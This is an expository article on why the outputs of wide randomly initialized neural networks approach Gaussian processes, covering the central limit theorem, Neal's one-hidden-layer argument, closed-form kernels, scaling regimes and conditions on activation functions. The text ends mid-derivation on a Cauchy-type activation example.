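# Central-limit arguments for Gaussian outputs of random neural networks

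## Random networks, Gaussian processes and the central limit theorem

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, with many adjustable parameters that training fits to data. Training usually starts from random parameters, so the untrained network computes a random function, and a different draw of the parameters gives a different function. When the layers contain many units, this random function closely resembles a Gaussian process, which extends the bell curve from single numbers to whole functions. Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, showed this in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer.

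The usual explanation is that a random network's output is a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian when there are enough of them (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026, *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*). This is nearly a proof for networks with one hidden layer, but it is missing a step for deeper networks, whose terms are no longer independent.

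### Networks with random weights

In a fully connected network every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer below. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, writes the computation as a recursion. The input $x$ is a list of $n_0$ numbers, and unit $i$ of the first layer computes

$$z^{(1)}_i(x) = b^{(1)}_i + \sum_{k=1}^{n_0} W^{(1)}_{ik}\,x_k .$$

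Every later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it:

$$z^{(\ell+1)}_i(x) = b^{(\ell+1)}_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n_\ell} W^{(\ell+1)}_{ij}\,\phi\big(z^{(\ell)}_j(x)\big).$$

The weights $W$ and biases $b$ are the network's parameters. A unit's preactivation $z$ is a weighted sum plus a bias. Each summand in the weighted sum is a weight times the output of one unit below. Each unit applies a fixed nonlinear activation function $\phi$, such as $\tanh(u)$ or $\max(u,0)$, to its preactivation and passes the result upward. Without $\phi$, the whole network would reduce to a linear map.

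The width $n_\ell$ is the number of units in hidden layer $\ell$, and the depth $L$ is the number of hidden layers. The network's output is the last set of preactivations, $z^{(L+1)}$, with no activation function applied, so a statement about preactivations also applies to the output.

Each weight is drawn independently from a probability distribution. In Hanin's setup, a weight feeding layer $\ell+1$ has mean zero and variance $C_W/n_\ell$, and each bias is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $C_b$, where $C_W$ and $C_b$ are constants. Variances of independent terms add, so if the weights had the same variance at every width, the variance of a preactivation would grow in proportion to $n_\ell$, the number of units below it. Dividing the weight variance by $n_\ell$ cancels this growth.

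Only the parameters are random. The input $x$ is fixed, so "the probability that $z(x)$ exceeds 1" means the fraction of networks, over many independent draws of the parameters, whose preactivation at $x$ exceeds 1.

### Who uses the Gaussian claim

Bayesian statisticians were the first to use the central-limit argument. They express what they believe about a model before seeing data as a prior, a probability distribution over its parameters, but nobody has beliefs about the individual weights of a network. Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, pointed out that the important prior is the one over functions, which the prior over weights implies, and looked for choices under which it converges as the number of hidden units grows. *Computing with infinite networks*, a paper by Christopher Williams from the same period, concedes that an infinitely wide network can be expected to overfit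 if its weights are fitted by maximum likelihood, but a Bayesian has little reason to choose the size of a model by the amount of data. If the prior over functions is a Gaussian process with a known covariance, predictions can also be computed by ordinary matrix operations, with "no actual network needed", as Neal (2022) remarks in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*.

Researchers also study random networks because most training algorithms are versions of gradient descent from a random starting point, so the distribution of random networks describes the initial conditions. Hanin adds that in some regimes, with caveats about network size and the scale of the weights, training provably stays close to a linear approximation around that starting point, so the initial statistics shape the rest of training. Wiederhold and colleagues list other uses of the limit, including ranking candidate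 network designs without training them. Physicists use the limit too. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats an infinitely wide network as a generalized free field theory, the lectures' term for a Gaussian distribution over functions.

### Sums of many independent terms

Central-limit arguments for random networks rely mainly on two theorems about sums of independent and identically distributed random variables $X_1, X_2, \dots$. Identically distributed means that the variables all have the same distribution, and independent means that knowing the values of some of them gives no information about the others.

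By the law of large numbers, if the $X_i$ have mean $\mu$, then for any tolerance $a>0$ the probability that the average of the first $n$ lies within $a$ of $\mu$ tends to 1 as $n$ grows. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Central Limit Theorem and the Law of Large Numbers*, give the example of a fair coin. The share of heads lands between 0.4 and 0.6 with probability 0.656 after 10 tosses, 0.965 after 100, and practically 1 after 1,000.

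The central limit theorem describes random fluctuations after suitable rescaling, and the convergence it establishes is convergence in distribution. A sequence $Y_n$ converges in distribution to $Y$ if $\mathbb{E}f(Y_n)\to\mathbb{E}f(Y)$ for every bounded continuous function $f$. For real-valued random variables, this is equivalent to $P(Y_n\le t)\to P(Y\le t)$ at every $t$ where the right-hand side is continuous. The definition compares only distributions, so the values themselves need not converge. Nobel (2023), in *Overview of Weak Convergence and the CLT*, gives the example $Y_n=(-1)^nY$ with $Y$ standard normal, where every $Y_n$ has the same distribution as $Y$ but the values keep alternating in sign. Similarly, as a random network gets wider, the distribution of its function over random draws converges, but the network does not approach any particular function.

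Nobel also warns that convergence in distribution does not imply that the means converge to the mean of the limit. A variable that equals $n$ with probability $1/n$ and 0 otherwise converges to 0, but its mean is always 1. Proving that preactivations become Gaussian therefore does not by itself show that their finite-width variances approach the variance of the limit.

Now the theorem. If the $X_i$ are independent and identically distributed with mean 0 and finite variance $\sigma^2$, then

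$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n X_i \;\to\; N(0,\sigma^2)\quad\text{in distribution.}$$

For 100 tosses of a fair coin, the normal approximation gives a probability of 0.954 for getting between 40 and 60 heads inclusive, while the exact value is 0.965. Most of the gap comes from approximating whole numbers by a continuous curve. Taking the area under the curve from 39.5 to 60.5 instead raises the estimate to 0.964.

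The standard proof, which UW-Madison's *Lecture 20* (2015) sets out, is short enough to give, and it shows where the finite variance enters. Take $\sigma=1$ and let $\psi(t)=\mathbb{E}[e^{\mathrm{i}tX_1}]$, the characteristic function of one term, which determines its distribution completely. Because the variance is finite, $\psi(s)=1-s^2/2+R(s)$, with a remainder $R(s)$ that shrinks faster than $s^2$ as $s\to0$. Independence turns the characteristic function of the scaled sum into a product of $n$ equal factors:

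$$\psi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt n}\right)^{n}=\left(1-\frac{t^2}{2n}+R\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt n}\right)\right)^{n}\;\to\; e^{-t^2/2}.$$

The limit is the characteristic function of the standard normal distribution. The other details of the individual terms' distribution affected only $R$, which has vanished. If the variance is infinite, the expansion fails at its second term, and the sum generally does not become normal under this scaling. The theorem extends to independent terms with different distributions, provided that no single term keeps a share of the total variance that does not vanish in the limit, which is roughly the Lindeberg condition.

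### Several inputs at once

A random network's values at two inputs come from the same weights and are usually correlated. To describe the network as a function, the Gaussian claim therefore has to cover the joint distribution of these values, not only the distribution at a single input.

A random vector is jointly Gaussian if every linear combination of its components is normal, counting a constant as a normal variable of variance zero. A Gaussian process is a random function $G$ whose values $G(x_1),\dots,G(x_m)$ at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. If its mean is zero, as it is throughout this subject, its distribution is determined by the kernel $K(x,x')=\mathbb{E}[G(x)G(x')]$, the covariance of its values at two inputs.

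Suppose the $X_i$ are independent, identically distributed random vectors with mean zero and finite covariance matrix $\Sigma$. By the multivariate central limit theorem, $n^{-1/2}\sum_i X_i$ converges in distribution to a jointly Gaussian vector with covariance $\Sigma$. Nobel notes that $\Sigma$ need not be positive definite, so some linear combinations of the components may have zero variance. For example, in a network with no biases and $\phi(u)=\max(u,0)$, doubling the input doubles every preactivation, so the output at $2x$ minus twice the output at $x$ is always zero.

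The vector theorem follows from the scalar one by a result that Harald Cramér and Herman Wold published in 1936. A sequence of random vectors $Y_n$ converges in distribution to $Y$ if and only if $a\cdot Y_n$ converges in distribution to $a\cdot Y$ for every fixed vector $a$. For any $a$, the numbers $a\cdot X_i$ are independent and identically distributed with mean zero and variance $a^{\top}\Sigma a$, so the scalar theorem gives the limit $N(0,a^{\top}\Sigma a)$. This is the distribution of $a\cdot Y$ when $Y$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Later proofs about networks use the same method, replacing the outputs at several inputs with one arbitrary linear combination of them.

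The condition has to hold for every vector $a$. Checking the components one at a time is not enough, because it covers only the vectors that point along the axes.

Convergence at every finite set of inputs does not by itself imply convergence of the random functions, for instance of their maximum over a region. Hanin proves this stronger convergence on compact sets of inputs. Below, convergence refers to finite sets of inputs unless the text mentions whole functions.

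### Uncorrelated, independent, and independent given something else

Two variables are uncorrelated if their covariance is zero, and independent if knowing one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. Independence implies zero covariance whenever the variances are finite. The converse is false, though people often assume it. In *A Rant About Uncorrelated Normal Random Variables*, Rosenthal (2005) reports asking on a doctoral examination in statistics whether uncorrelated normal variables must be independent, and that no student answered correctly.

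His counterexample takes a standard normal $X$ and an independent fair sign $Z=\pm1$, and sets $Y=XZ$. Then $Y$ is also standard normal, and the covariance is $\mathbb{E}[X^2]\,\mathbb{E}[Z]=0$. But $|X|=|Y|$, so the two are far from independent. They are not jointly Gaussian either, since $X+Y$ is zero with probability $1/2$, which is impossible for a normal variable with positive variance. The combination $a_1X+a_2Y$ is normal when $a_1$ or $a_2$ is zero but not when both are nonzero, so checking only along the axes would wrongly suggest that $X$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian.

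Jointly Gaussian variables are independent if and only if they are uncorrelated. The characteristic function of a centred Gaussian vector is $e^{-t^{\top}\Sigma t/2}$. When the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are all zero, the exponent splits into a sum with one term per component, so the function factors and the components are independent.

Two variables can also be independent given a third, meaning that once the third is known, learning one of the two does not help predict the other. A class exercise from the University of Washington (2025) uses two coins, one fair and one that lands heads with probability 0.85. A die roll selects a coin, and the player flips it twice. The flips are independent given the coin. If the coin is unknown, they are dependent, because a first head makes the biased coin more likely and raises the probability of a second head from 0.675 to about 0.72.

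A variation on Rosenthal's example shows what this does to a sum. Let $G$ be one standard normal variable, let $\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\dots$ be independent fair signs, and add up the terms $G\varepsilon_i$. Each term is standard normal and any two are uncorrelated, yet

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n G\varepsilon_i = G\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i$$

converges to a product of two independent normal variables. Its variance is 1, but its fourth moment is 9, where a standard normal has 3. Given $G$, the terms are independent, the central limit theorem applies, and the limit is normal with variance $G^2$. The randomness of that variance is what spoils the result. Deeper layers of a network have the same structure, with the layer below in the role of $G$, and whether their preactivations become Gaussian depends on whether the randomness of the variance dies out as the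 layers widen.

### The claim and the standard example

The claim under study is that, as the hidden widths of a random network of fixed depth grow to infinity, the preactivations of a unit above the first layer at any finite set of inputs converge in distribution to the values of a Gaussian process. This process has mean zero and a kernel $K$ that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the distribution of the parameters.

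The first layer is a separate case because its sum runs over the $n_0$ input coordinates, and $n_0$ stays fixed as the network widens. The first-layer preactivations are exactly Gaussian at every width if the weights and biases there are Gaussian, but widening the network does not make the preactivations Gaussian otherwise.

All numerical examples use the same network, called the standard example. It has no biases, every hidden layer has width $n$, and the activation function is $\phi(u)=\sqrt2\,\max(u,0)$. The weights above the first layer are Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/n$. In Hanin's notation, $C_W=1$ and $C_b=0$. First-layer weights have variance $1/n_0$, and the input satisfies $\sum_k x_k^2=n_0$, so each first-layer preactivation has variance 1.

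The factor $\sqrt2$ keeps that variance at 1 from layer to layer. Preactivations are symmetric about zero, so $\max(z,0)^2$ has half the mean of $z^2$. Squaring $\sqrt2$ gives a factor of 2 that cancels the half, so $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]=\mathbb{E}[z^2]=1$. A preactivation in the next layer is a sum of $n$ terms, each of variance $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]/n=1/n$, so its variance is also 1. This is exact at every width and in every layer. Without the $\sqrt2$, the variance would halve at each layer and fall below a thousandth after ten layers.

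At width 100, a second-layer preactivation is a sum of 100 terms, each with standard deviation 0.1. On average, half of these terms are exactly zero, because a unit outputs zero when its preactivation is negative.

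## The argument for one hidden layer

Neal (1994) collects a network's values at several inputs into one vector, writes that vector as a sum with one independent term per hidden unit, and applies the multivariate central limit theorem. He presented the argument in a University of Toronto technical report in March 1994 and in his doctoral thesis of the same year, which became a book in 1996. The argument is short because units in the first hidden layer share no parameters.

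### One random vector for each hidden unit

Take a network with one hidden layer of width $n$ and a single output $f(x)$. Without the layer indices, the output is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_j\,\phi(z_j(x)),$$

where $z_j(x)$ is the preactivation of hidden unit $j$, $W_j$ is the weight from that unit to the output, and $b$ is the output bias. All hidden units have the same distribution, so $z(x)$ with no index stands for the preactivation of any one of them.

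The next step is to choose the variance of the output weights. Suppose they have mean zero and variance $v$. They are independent of each other and of the hidden layer, so the product of two different summands has mean zero and the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(x) = C_b + n\,v\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z(x))^2].$$

If $v$ is fixed, the output variance grows with the width, while $v=C_W/n$ holds it at $C_b+C_W\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z(x))^2]$. If $v=1/n^2$, the sum vanishes as $n$ grows and only the bias remains. In his lecture slides *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, Neal (2012) plots functions from networks with 1 and with 100 hidden units, lowering the standard deviation of the output weights from 4 to 0.4 to keep the vertical scale the same. In a later talk, he points out that each output weight goes to zero under this scaling, so no hidden unit matters individually in the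 limit.

The output weights also need a mean of zero, because even a small nonzero mean can shift the output of a wide network by a large amount. In the standard example, the average output of a hidden unit is $1/\sqrt\pi\approx0.564$. If the output weights had a mean of a tenth of their standard deviation, the network's output would shift by about $0.056\sqrt n$. At width 10,000 that shift is 5.6, while the output's standard deviation should be 1.

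Now fix inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and stack the outputs into one vector $F=(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_m))$. Write each weight as $W_j=\sqrt{C_W/n}\,\widehat W_j$, where $\widehat W_j$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Then

$$F = b\,(1,\dots,1) + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n X_j,\qquad X_j=\sqrt{C_W}\;\widehat W_j\,\big(\phi(z_j(x_1)),\dots,\phi(z_j(x_m))\big).$$

Each hidden unit contributes one random vector, with one component per input. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) uses the same arrangement for networks with several outputs, so two inputs and $L$ outputs give a vector of length $2L$.

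The theorem requires four things of the vectors $X_j$, and all of them are easy to check here.

- They are independent, because $X_j$ depends only on the weights and bias going into unit $j$ and the one weight coming out of it. The inputs are not random.
- They are identically distributed, because every unit draws its parameters from the same distributions. The distribution of $X_j$ also does not change with $n$, since the factor $1/\sqrt n$ stands outside the sum.
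- They have mean zero, because $\widehat W_j$ has mean zero and is independent of the hidden layer.
- Their covariance matrix is finite if $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z(x))^2]$ is finite at each input.

*From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves, 2026) proves the one-layer limit under essentially these conditions, using the Cramér–Wold method. The finite-variance condition holds for $\tanh$ because it is bounded, and for $\max(u,0)$ with Gaussian preactivations because it grows no faster than $|u|$. Neal's report also treats output weights with infinite variance, for which other stable laws can replace the Gaussian.

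The components of a single $X_j$ are usually dependent, since they come from the same hidden unit. The theorem allows this because it requires independence only between different units.

A Bayesian who is unsure how large the output weights should be might first draw their variance at random and then draw all the weights with that variance. *Computing with infinite networks* notes that the hidden units are then dependent, so the central limit theorem no longer applies. The limit is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, as in the earlier example of the terms $G\varepsilon_i$.

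### Why the inputs need to be handled together

Applying the ordinary central limit theorem at each input is not enough to conclude that the function is a Gaussian process, and a small network shows why. Let the activation function be the sign function, which is $1$ for positive numbers and $-1$ for negative ones, and let the network have no biases, Gaussian first-layer weights and Gaussian output weights of variance $1/n$.

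At a single input, each summand is a Gaussian weight whose sign may have flipped, so it is still Gaussian with variance $1/n$. The summands are independent, so across random draws of the network, the output is exactly standard normal at every width, even with one hidden unit.

But a network with one hidden unit can only output $W$ or $-W$. At two orthogonal inputs $x$ and $x'$, the hidden unit's preactivations are independent, so their signs disagree with probability $1/2$, and then $f(x)+f(x')=0$. The two outputs are Rosenthal's uncorrelated pair from the previous section, so they are not jointly Gaussian.

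Widening the network fixes the problem. At width $n$, the sum $f(x)+f(x')$ is exactly zero only if the signs disagree at every hidden unit, which has probability $2^{-n}$, or less than one in a thousand at width 10. By the multivariate theorem, the rest of the joint distribution also becomes Gaussian as $n$ grows, which arguments about one input at a time cannot show.

### Reading off the kernel

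The theorem says that $n^{-1/2}\sum_j X_j$ converges in distribution to a Gaussian vector with the covariance matrix of a single $X_j$. The bias adds the same independent Gaussian number to every component, which keeps the vector Gaussian and raises every entry of the covariance matrix by $C_b$. The limiting covariance of the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ is therefore

$$K(x,x') = C_b + C_W\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z(x))\,\phi(z(x'))\big].$$

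The covariance between the network's outputs at inputs $x$ and $x'$ equals the kernel $K(x,x')$ at every width, by the same calculation that gave the variance. Increasing the width therefore changes the shape of the joint distribution but not its covariance.

The output weights affect the limit only through their variance, so weights that are $\pm1/\sqrt n$ with equal probability give the same limit as Gaussian weights of variance $1/n$. The output bias is a single term rather than a sum over neurons, so, as Hanin observes, a bias with a fixed non-Gaussian distribution leaves the output non-Gaussian at any width. He mentions two remedies, letting the variance of the biases shrink with the width or making the biases Gaussian, and chooses the second. The first-layer parameters affect the kernel through the expectation, which can depend on their whole distribution.

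If the network has several outputs, the limiting covariance between any two of them is zero, since their weights are independent and have mean zero. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, point out that the outputs are jointly Gaussian in the limit, so zero covariance makes them independent even though they share hidden units. At finite width they are generally dependent, contrary to a remark in Neal's thesis.

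### Kernels in closed form

Neal's argument proves that the limit exists but leaves the kernel as an integral over the first-layer parameters. For this reason, Williams called the argument an existence proof in *Computing with infinite networks* (1996), and evaluated the integral for two kinds of hidden unit with Gaussian weights.

One of these uses the error function, $\mathrm{erf}(u)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^u e^{-s^2}ds$, an S-shaped curve much like $\tanh$. Let $\kappa(x,x')$ be the covariance of a first-layer preactivation at the two inputs. Williams introduced a dummy parameter into the integral, differentiated with respect to it and integrated by parts, which gives

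$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z(x))\phi(z(x'))]=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{2\kappa(x,x')}{\sqrt{(1+2\kappa(x,x))(1+2\kappa(x',x'))}}.$$

When the first-layer weights are very large, the error function is close to the sign function, and this expression approaches $1-2t/\pi$, where $t$ is the angle between the inputs. Opposite inputs then have outputs with correlation $-1$. The corresponding integral for $\tanh$ has no simple closed form. As is usual, Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves replace $\tanh(u)$ by $\mathrm{erf}(\sqrt\pi u/2)$, which has the same slope at zero, and use Williams's formula.

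Williams's other case is a hidden unit that responds in a Gaussian bump around a randomly placed centre. Its kernel is a squared exponential multiplied by factors that decay away from the origin. The squared exponential depends only on the distance between the inputs and is popular in Gaussian-process statistics. As the centres are spread over an ever larger region, the decay disappears and only the squared exponential remains. Williams notes in a footnote that this would require $C_W$ to go to infinity, so the central limit theorem would no longer hold and the process would not be Gaussian.

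The standard example uses a multiple of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(u,0)$, as its activation function. In *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, Cho and Saul derived the matching kernel as one of a family they called arc-cosine kernels. They wanted similarity measures for support vector machines, which classify inputs using similarity scores between pairs, and derived them by imagining a layer of infinitely many random units.

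The formula takes only a few lines to derive. In the standard example the preactivations $z(x)$ and $z(x')$ are jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation $\cos t$. Such a pair can be written as $z(x)=R\cos\alpha$ and $z(x')=R\cos(\alpha-t)$, where $\alpha$ is a uniformly random angle and $R$ is an independent random length with $\mathbb{E}[R^2]=2$. Both preactivations are positive when $\alpha$ lies between $t-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, and otherwise the product of the unit's two outputs is zero. The factor $\sqrt2$ in $\phi$ contributes another 2 to the product, so

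$$K(x,x')=2\cdot2\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{t-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\alpha\,\cos(\alpha-t)\,d\alpha=\frac1\pi\big(\sin t+(\pi-t)\cos t\big).$$

For inputs of other lengths the result is multiplied by $\|x\|\,\|x'\|/n_0$.

### The standard example at two orthogonal inputs

At $t=0$ the formula gives 1, the variance of the output. For two orthogonal inputs $t=\pi/2$, so $\sin t=1$, $\cos t=0$ and the kernel is $1/\pi\approx0.318$. As the width grows, the joint distribution of the two outputs approaches a Gaussian with variances 1 and correlation 0.318. Other angles give the following values.

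| Angle between inputs | Correlation of first-layer preactivations | Correlation of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.609 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.318 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.109 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

The outputs at 90° are positively correlated because $\phi$ is never negative, even though each hidden unit's preactivations at the two inputs are independent. Every hidden unit has an average output of $1/\sqrt\pi$ at both inputs, so $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ both contain the term $\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\sum_j W_j$. The variance of this shared term is $1/\pi$, which accounts for the whole covariance. With $\tanh$ and no biases, each unit's average output would be zero, and orthogonal inputs would give uncorrelated outputs. At 180°, a ReLU unit that is active at one input outputs zero at the other, so no unit contributes to both outputs and the covariance is zero.

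To apply the Cramér–Wold method here, we consider the combination $a_1f(x)+a_2f(x')$ for any numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$. It is a sum of $n$ independent terms $W_j\big(a_1\phi(z_j(x))+a_2\phi(z_j(x'))\big)$, so the scalar central limit theorem makes it normal in the limit. Its variance is $a_1^2+a_2^2+2a_1a_2/\pi$. For example, $f(x)+f(x')$ has variance of about 2.64.

The same pair of inputs shows that the kernel depends on the distribution of the first-layer weights, not only on their variance. Let $x=(\sqrt2,0)$ and $x'=(0,\sqrt2)$, and replace the Gaussian first-layer weights with weights of the same variance that equal $\pm1/\sqrt2$ with equal probability. Each preactivation is now $\pm1$, and the two are still independent. The product $\phi(z(x))\phi(z(x'))$ equals 2 when both are positive, which has probability $1/4$, and 0 otherwise, so the correlation of the outputs is 0.5, compared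 with 0.318 for Gaussian weights. The limit is still a Gaussian process with variance 1 at each input.

The kernel also determines how rough the random functions are. For small angles $t$, the ReLU kernel is close to $1-t^2/2$, while the sign function's kernel, $1-2t/\pi$, falls in proportion to $t$. According to Neal's talk, smooth activation functions give smooth random functions, and step functions give functions that look locally like Brownian motion, the jagged path of a particle under random collisions.

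### From finite sets of inputs to a process

The argument so far gives a separate Gaussian vector for every finite list of inputs, but the claim is about a single random function on all inputs. The Kolmogorov extension theorem guarantees that a random function with these finite distributions exists, provided that they are consistent in two ways. Reordering the inputs must only reorder the entries of the vector, and dropping an input must give the distribution for the shorter list.

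These limits satisfy both conditions. Each is a Gaussian vector with mean zero whose covariance entry for $x$ and $x'$ is $K(x,x')$, whatever other inputs are on the list. Dropping an input therefore just deletes its row and column from the covariance matrix. Matthews and colleagues give this reasoning for the one-layer case, and *Infinitely Wide Tensor Networks as Gaussian Process* (2021) includes the consistency check as an explicit step in its one-layer proof.

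The theorem establishes that the limiting process exists. Convergence of whole functions is a stronger claim, because finite lists of inputs miss some features of a function. For example, if we add a spike of height 10 at a single uniformly random point to any random continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, the spike has zero chance of falling on any given finite list of inputs. The distributions at finite lists are therefore unchanged, but the function is no longer continuous and its maximum is usually different.

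Matthews and colleagues note that Neal's original work does not discuss these points. They restrict their theorem to a countable set of inputs, where convergence at finite lists of inputs is enough, and say that it does not cover continuity, boundedness or differentiability. For many practical purposes this restriction does not matter, since a prediction from a data set involves only finitely many inputs. Proving convergence of whole functions also requires tightness, which here means roughly that the functions neither run off to infinity nor oscillate ever more sharply as the width grows. Hanin says that, apart from tightness, the one-layer case follows immediately from the multivariate central limit theorem.

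### Dividing by the square root of the width, or by the width

Researchers who study training often use a different scaling, under which the Gaussian process disappears from the initial output. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) puts the alternatives in one formula:

$$f_\gamma(x)=\frac{1}{n^{\gamma}}\sum_{j=1}^n a_j\,\phi(z_j(x)),$$

where the $a_j$ are independent with mean zero and a variance that does not depend on $n$. The variance of $f_\gamma(x)$ is proportional to $n^{1-2\gamma}$, so among fixed powers of $n$ only $\gamma=1/2$ keeps it constant. This is the scaling used above, and the one in the usual Gaussian-process argument. Papers on training call it the neural tangent kernel scaling, or the Xavier normalization, as *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions* (2020) does.

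Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the mean-field scaling, in which the output is an average over hidden units. By the law of large numbers, the initial output tends to the mean of $a\,\phi(z(x))$, which is zero. With the activation function and input of the standard example and $a_j$ of variance 1, its standard deviation is 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000. Multiplying the output by $\sqrt n$ recovers the Gaussian process with the same kernel, because $\sqrt n\,f_1(x)$ and $f_{1/2}(x)$ are the same random variable at initialization. For $\gamma$ between $1/2$ and 1, the range that *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks* studies, the initial output also tends to zero, but more slowly.

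The reason to prefer $\gamma=1$ is that with $1/n$ scaling the preactivations change during training, so the hidden units can learn features of the data. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) contrasts this limit with the $1/\sqrt n$ limit, in which the preactivations barely change.

Under the mean-field scaling, the central limit theorem is still useful for describing deviations from a deterministic limit. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) studies the distribution of the hidden units' parameters during training. As the width grows, this distribution converges to a deterministic one that evolves by a fixed equation, and the paper proves a central limit theorem for the remaining fluctuations. *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) also multiplies the difference between the finite network and its limit by $\sqrt n$,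 and fully describes the distribution of the resulting output fluctuations.

The choice of scaling matters more in deep networks. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) considers independent weights of mean zero with the $1/n$ scaling in the hidden layers. The preactivations then vanish as the width grows. With more than two hidden layers the gradients vanish too, so training cannot move the network from its starting point.

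## Checking that variances are finite and no single term dominates

The one-layer argument relied on the vectors $X_j$ having finite covariance and a distribution that does not change with the width. An activation function that grows too fast can give the summands infinite variance, sometimes only from the second hidden layer on. If the weight distribution changes with the width, a few summands can dominate a unit's preactivation, which then stays non-Gaussian even though every variance is finite.

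### The variance of a summand

The central limit theorem applies to the summands $W_j\phi(z_j)$, so its variance condition concerns the whole product. The weight has mean zero and is independent of the layer below, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(W_j\phi(z_j)\big)=\mathbb{E}[W_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[\phi(z_j)^2].$$

Both factors have to be finite.

The weights usually have finite variance. Balasubramanian and Ross (2025), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, note that practitioners also initialize networks with uniform weights, and with Bernoulli weights when each weight is stored in very few bits. Like Gaussian weights, these have finite variance. Heavy-tailed distributions, which produce very large values fairly often, can have infinite variance. The limit is then usually a non-Gaussian stable law, as the next section explains.

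The factor $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]$ needs more care because the distribution of $z$ changes from layer to layer. Suppose the preactivations in one layer are Gaussian with variance $K$, as they are in the infinite-width limit. The variance in the next layer is then

$$K' = C_b + C_W\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2],\qquad z\sim N(0,K).$$

Hanin proves that this recursion gives the limiting variances at every depth. To check a deep network, we therefore compute $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]$ for the first hidden layer, find $K'$, and repeat with $K'$ in place of $K$. Checking one input at a time is enough, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds $|\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\phi(z')]|$ by $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z')^2]}$, so finite variances guarantee finite covariances. In the standard example the expectation is 1 in every layer.

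### How fast the activation function may grow

Proofs usually avoid the layer-by-layer calculation by limiting the growth of $\phi$. Matthews and colleagues assume a linear bound, which they call the linear envelope property: there are constants $c,m\ge0$ such that $|\phi(u)|\le c+m|u|$ for all $u$. Squaring this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]\le 2c^2+2m^2\,\mathbb{E}[z^2],$$

so a finite variance in one layer implies a finite variance in the next, and by repetition in all of them. This step does not use the Gaussian distribution of $z$, so it also holds at every finite width. The bound covers the sigmoid, $\tanh$, ReLU and most other functions in common use. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2023), in *Beyond IID weights*, adopt the same condition.

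Balasubramanian and Ross, and Celli (2026) in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, assume that the activation function is Lipschitz, meaning that $|\phi(u)-\phi(v)|\le M|u-v|$ for some constant $M$. This is stricter than the linear bound $|\phi(u)|\le c+m|u|$, which it implies with $c=|\phi(0)|$ and $m=M$.

Hanin allows faster growth. He assumes that $\phi$ is absolutely continuous, which rules out jumps, and that its derivative grows no faster than some power of $|u|$. The function itself then grows no faster than a power, and since a Gaussian variable has finite moments of every order, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]$ is finite for every $K$. The three conditions admit different functions:

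| Condition on $\phi$ | $\tanh$, ReLU | sign function | $u^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | yes | no | no |
| Linear bound | yes | yes | no |
| No jumps, derivative bounded by a power | yes | no | yes |

Activations that grow faster require the weights to have higher finite moments. With $\phi(u)=u^2$, the variance of a second-layer preactivation involves the fourth moment of $z^{(1)}$, and the variance in the third layer involves the eighth. Each extra layer doubles the order, so a network of finite width can have infinite output variance if some high moment of the first-layer weights is infinite. Hanin assumes that the weights have finite moments of every order, and proofs for deep networks generally need more than a finite variance. Bassetti and De Palma (2026), in *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights*, also assume finite moments for convolutional networks, which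 reuse the same small set of weights across an image. They bound moments from layer to layer with Rosenthal's inequality, which bounds a high moment of a sum of independent terms using the moments of the terms.

To show what the linear bound excludes, Matthews and colleagues construct an activation function that turns a Gaussian into a variable without a mean. Let $\Phi$ be the standard normal distribution function, so that $\Phi(z)$ is uniform between 0 and 1 when $z$ is standard normal. Applying the inverse distribution function of the Cauchy distribution to a uniform variable gives a Cauchy variable. The composition is

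$$\phi(u)=\tan\!\big(\pi(\Phi(u)-\tfrac12)\big).$$

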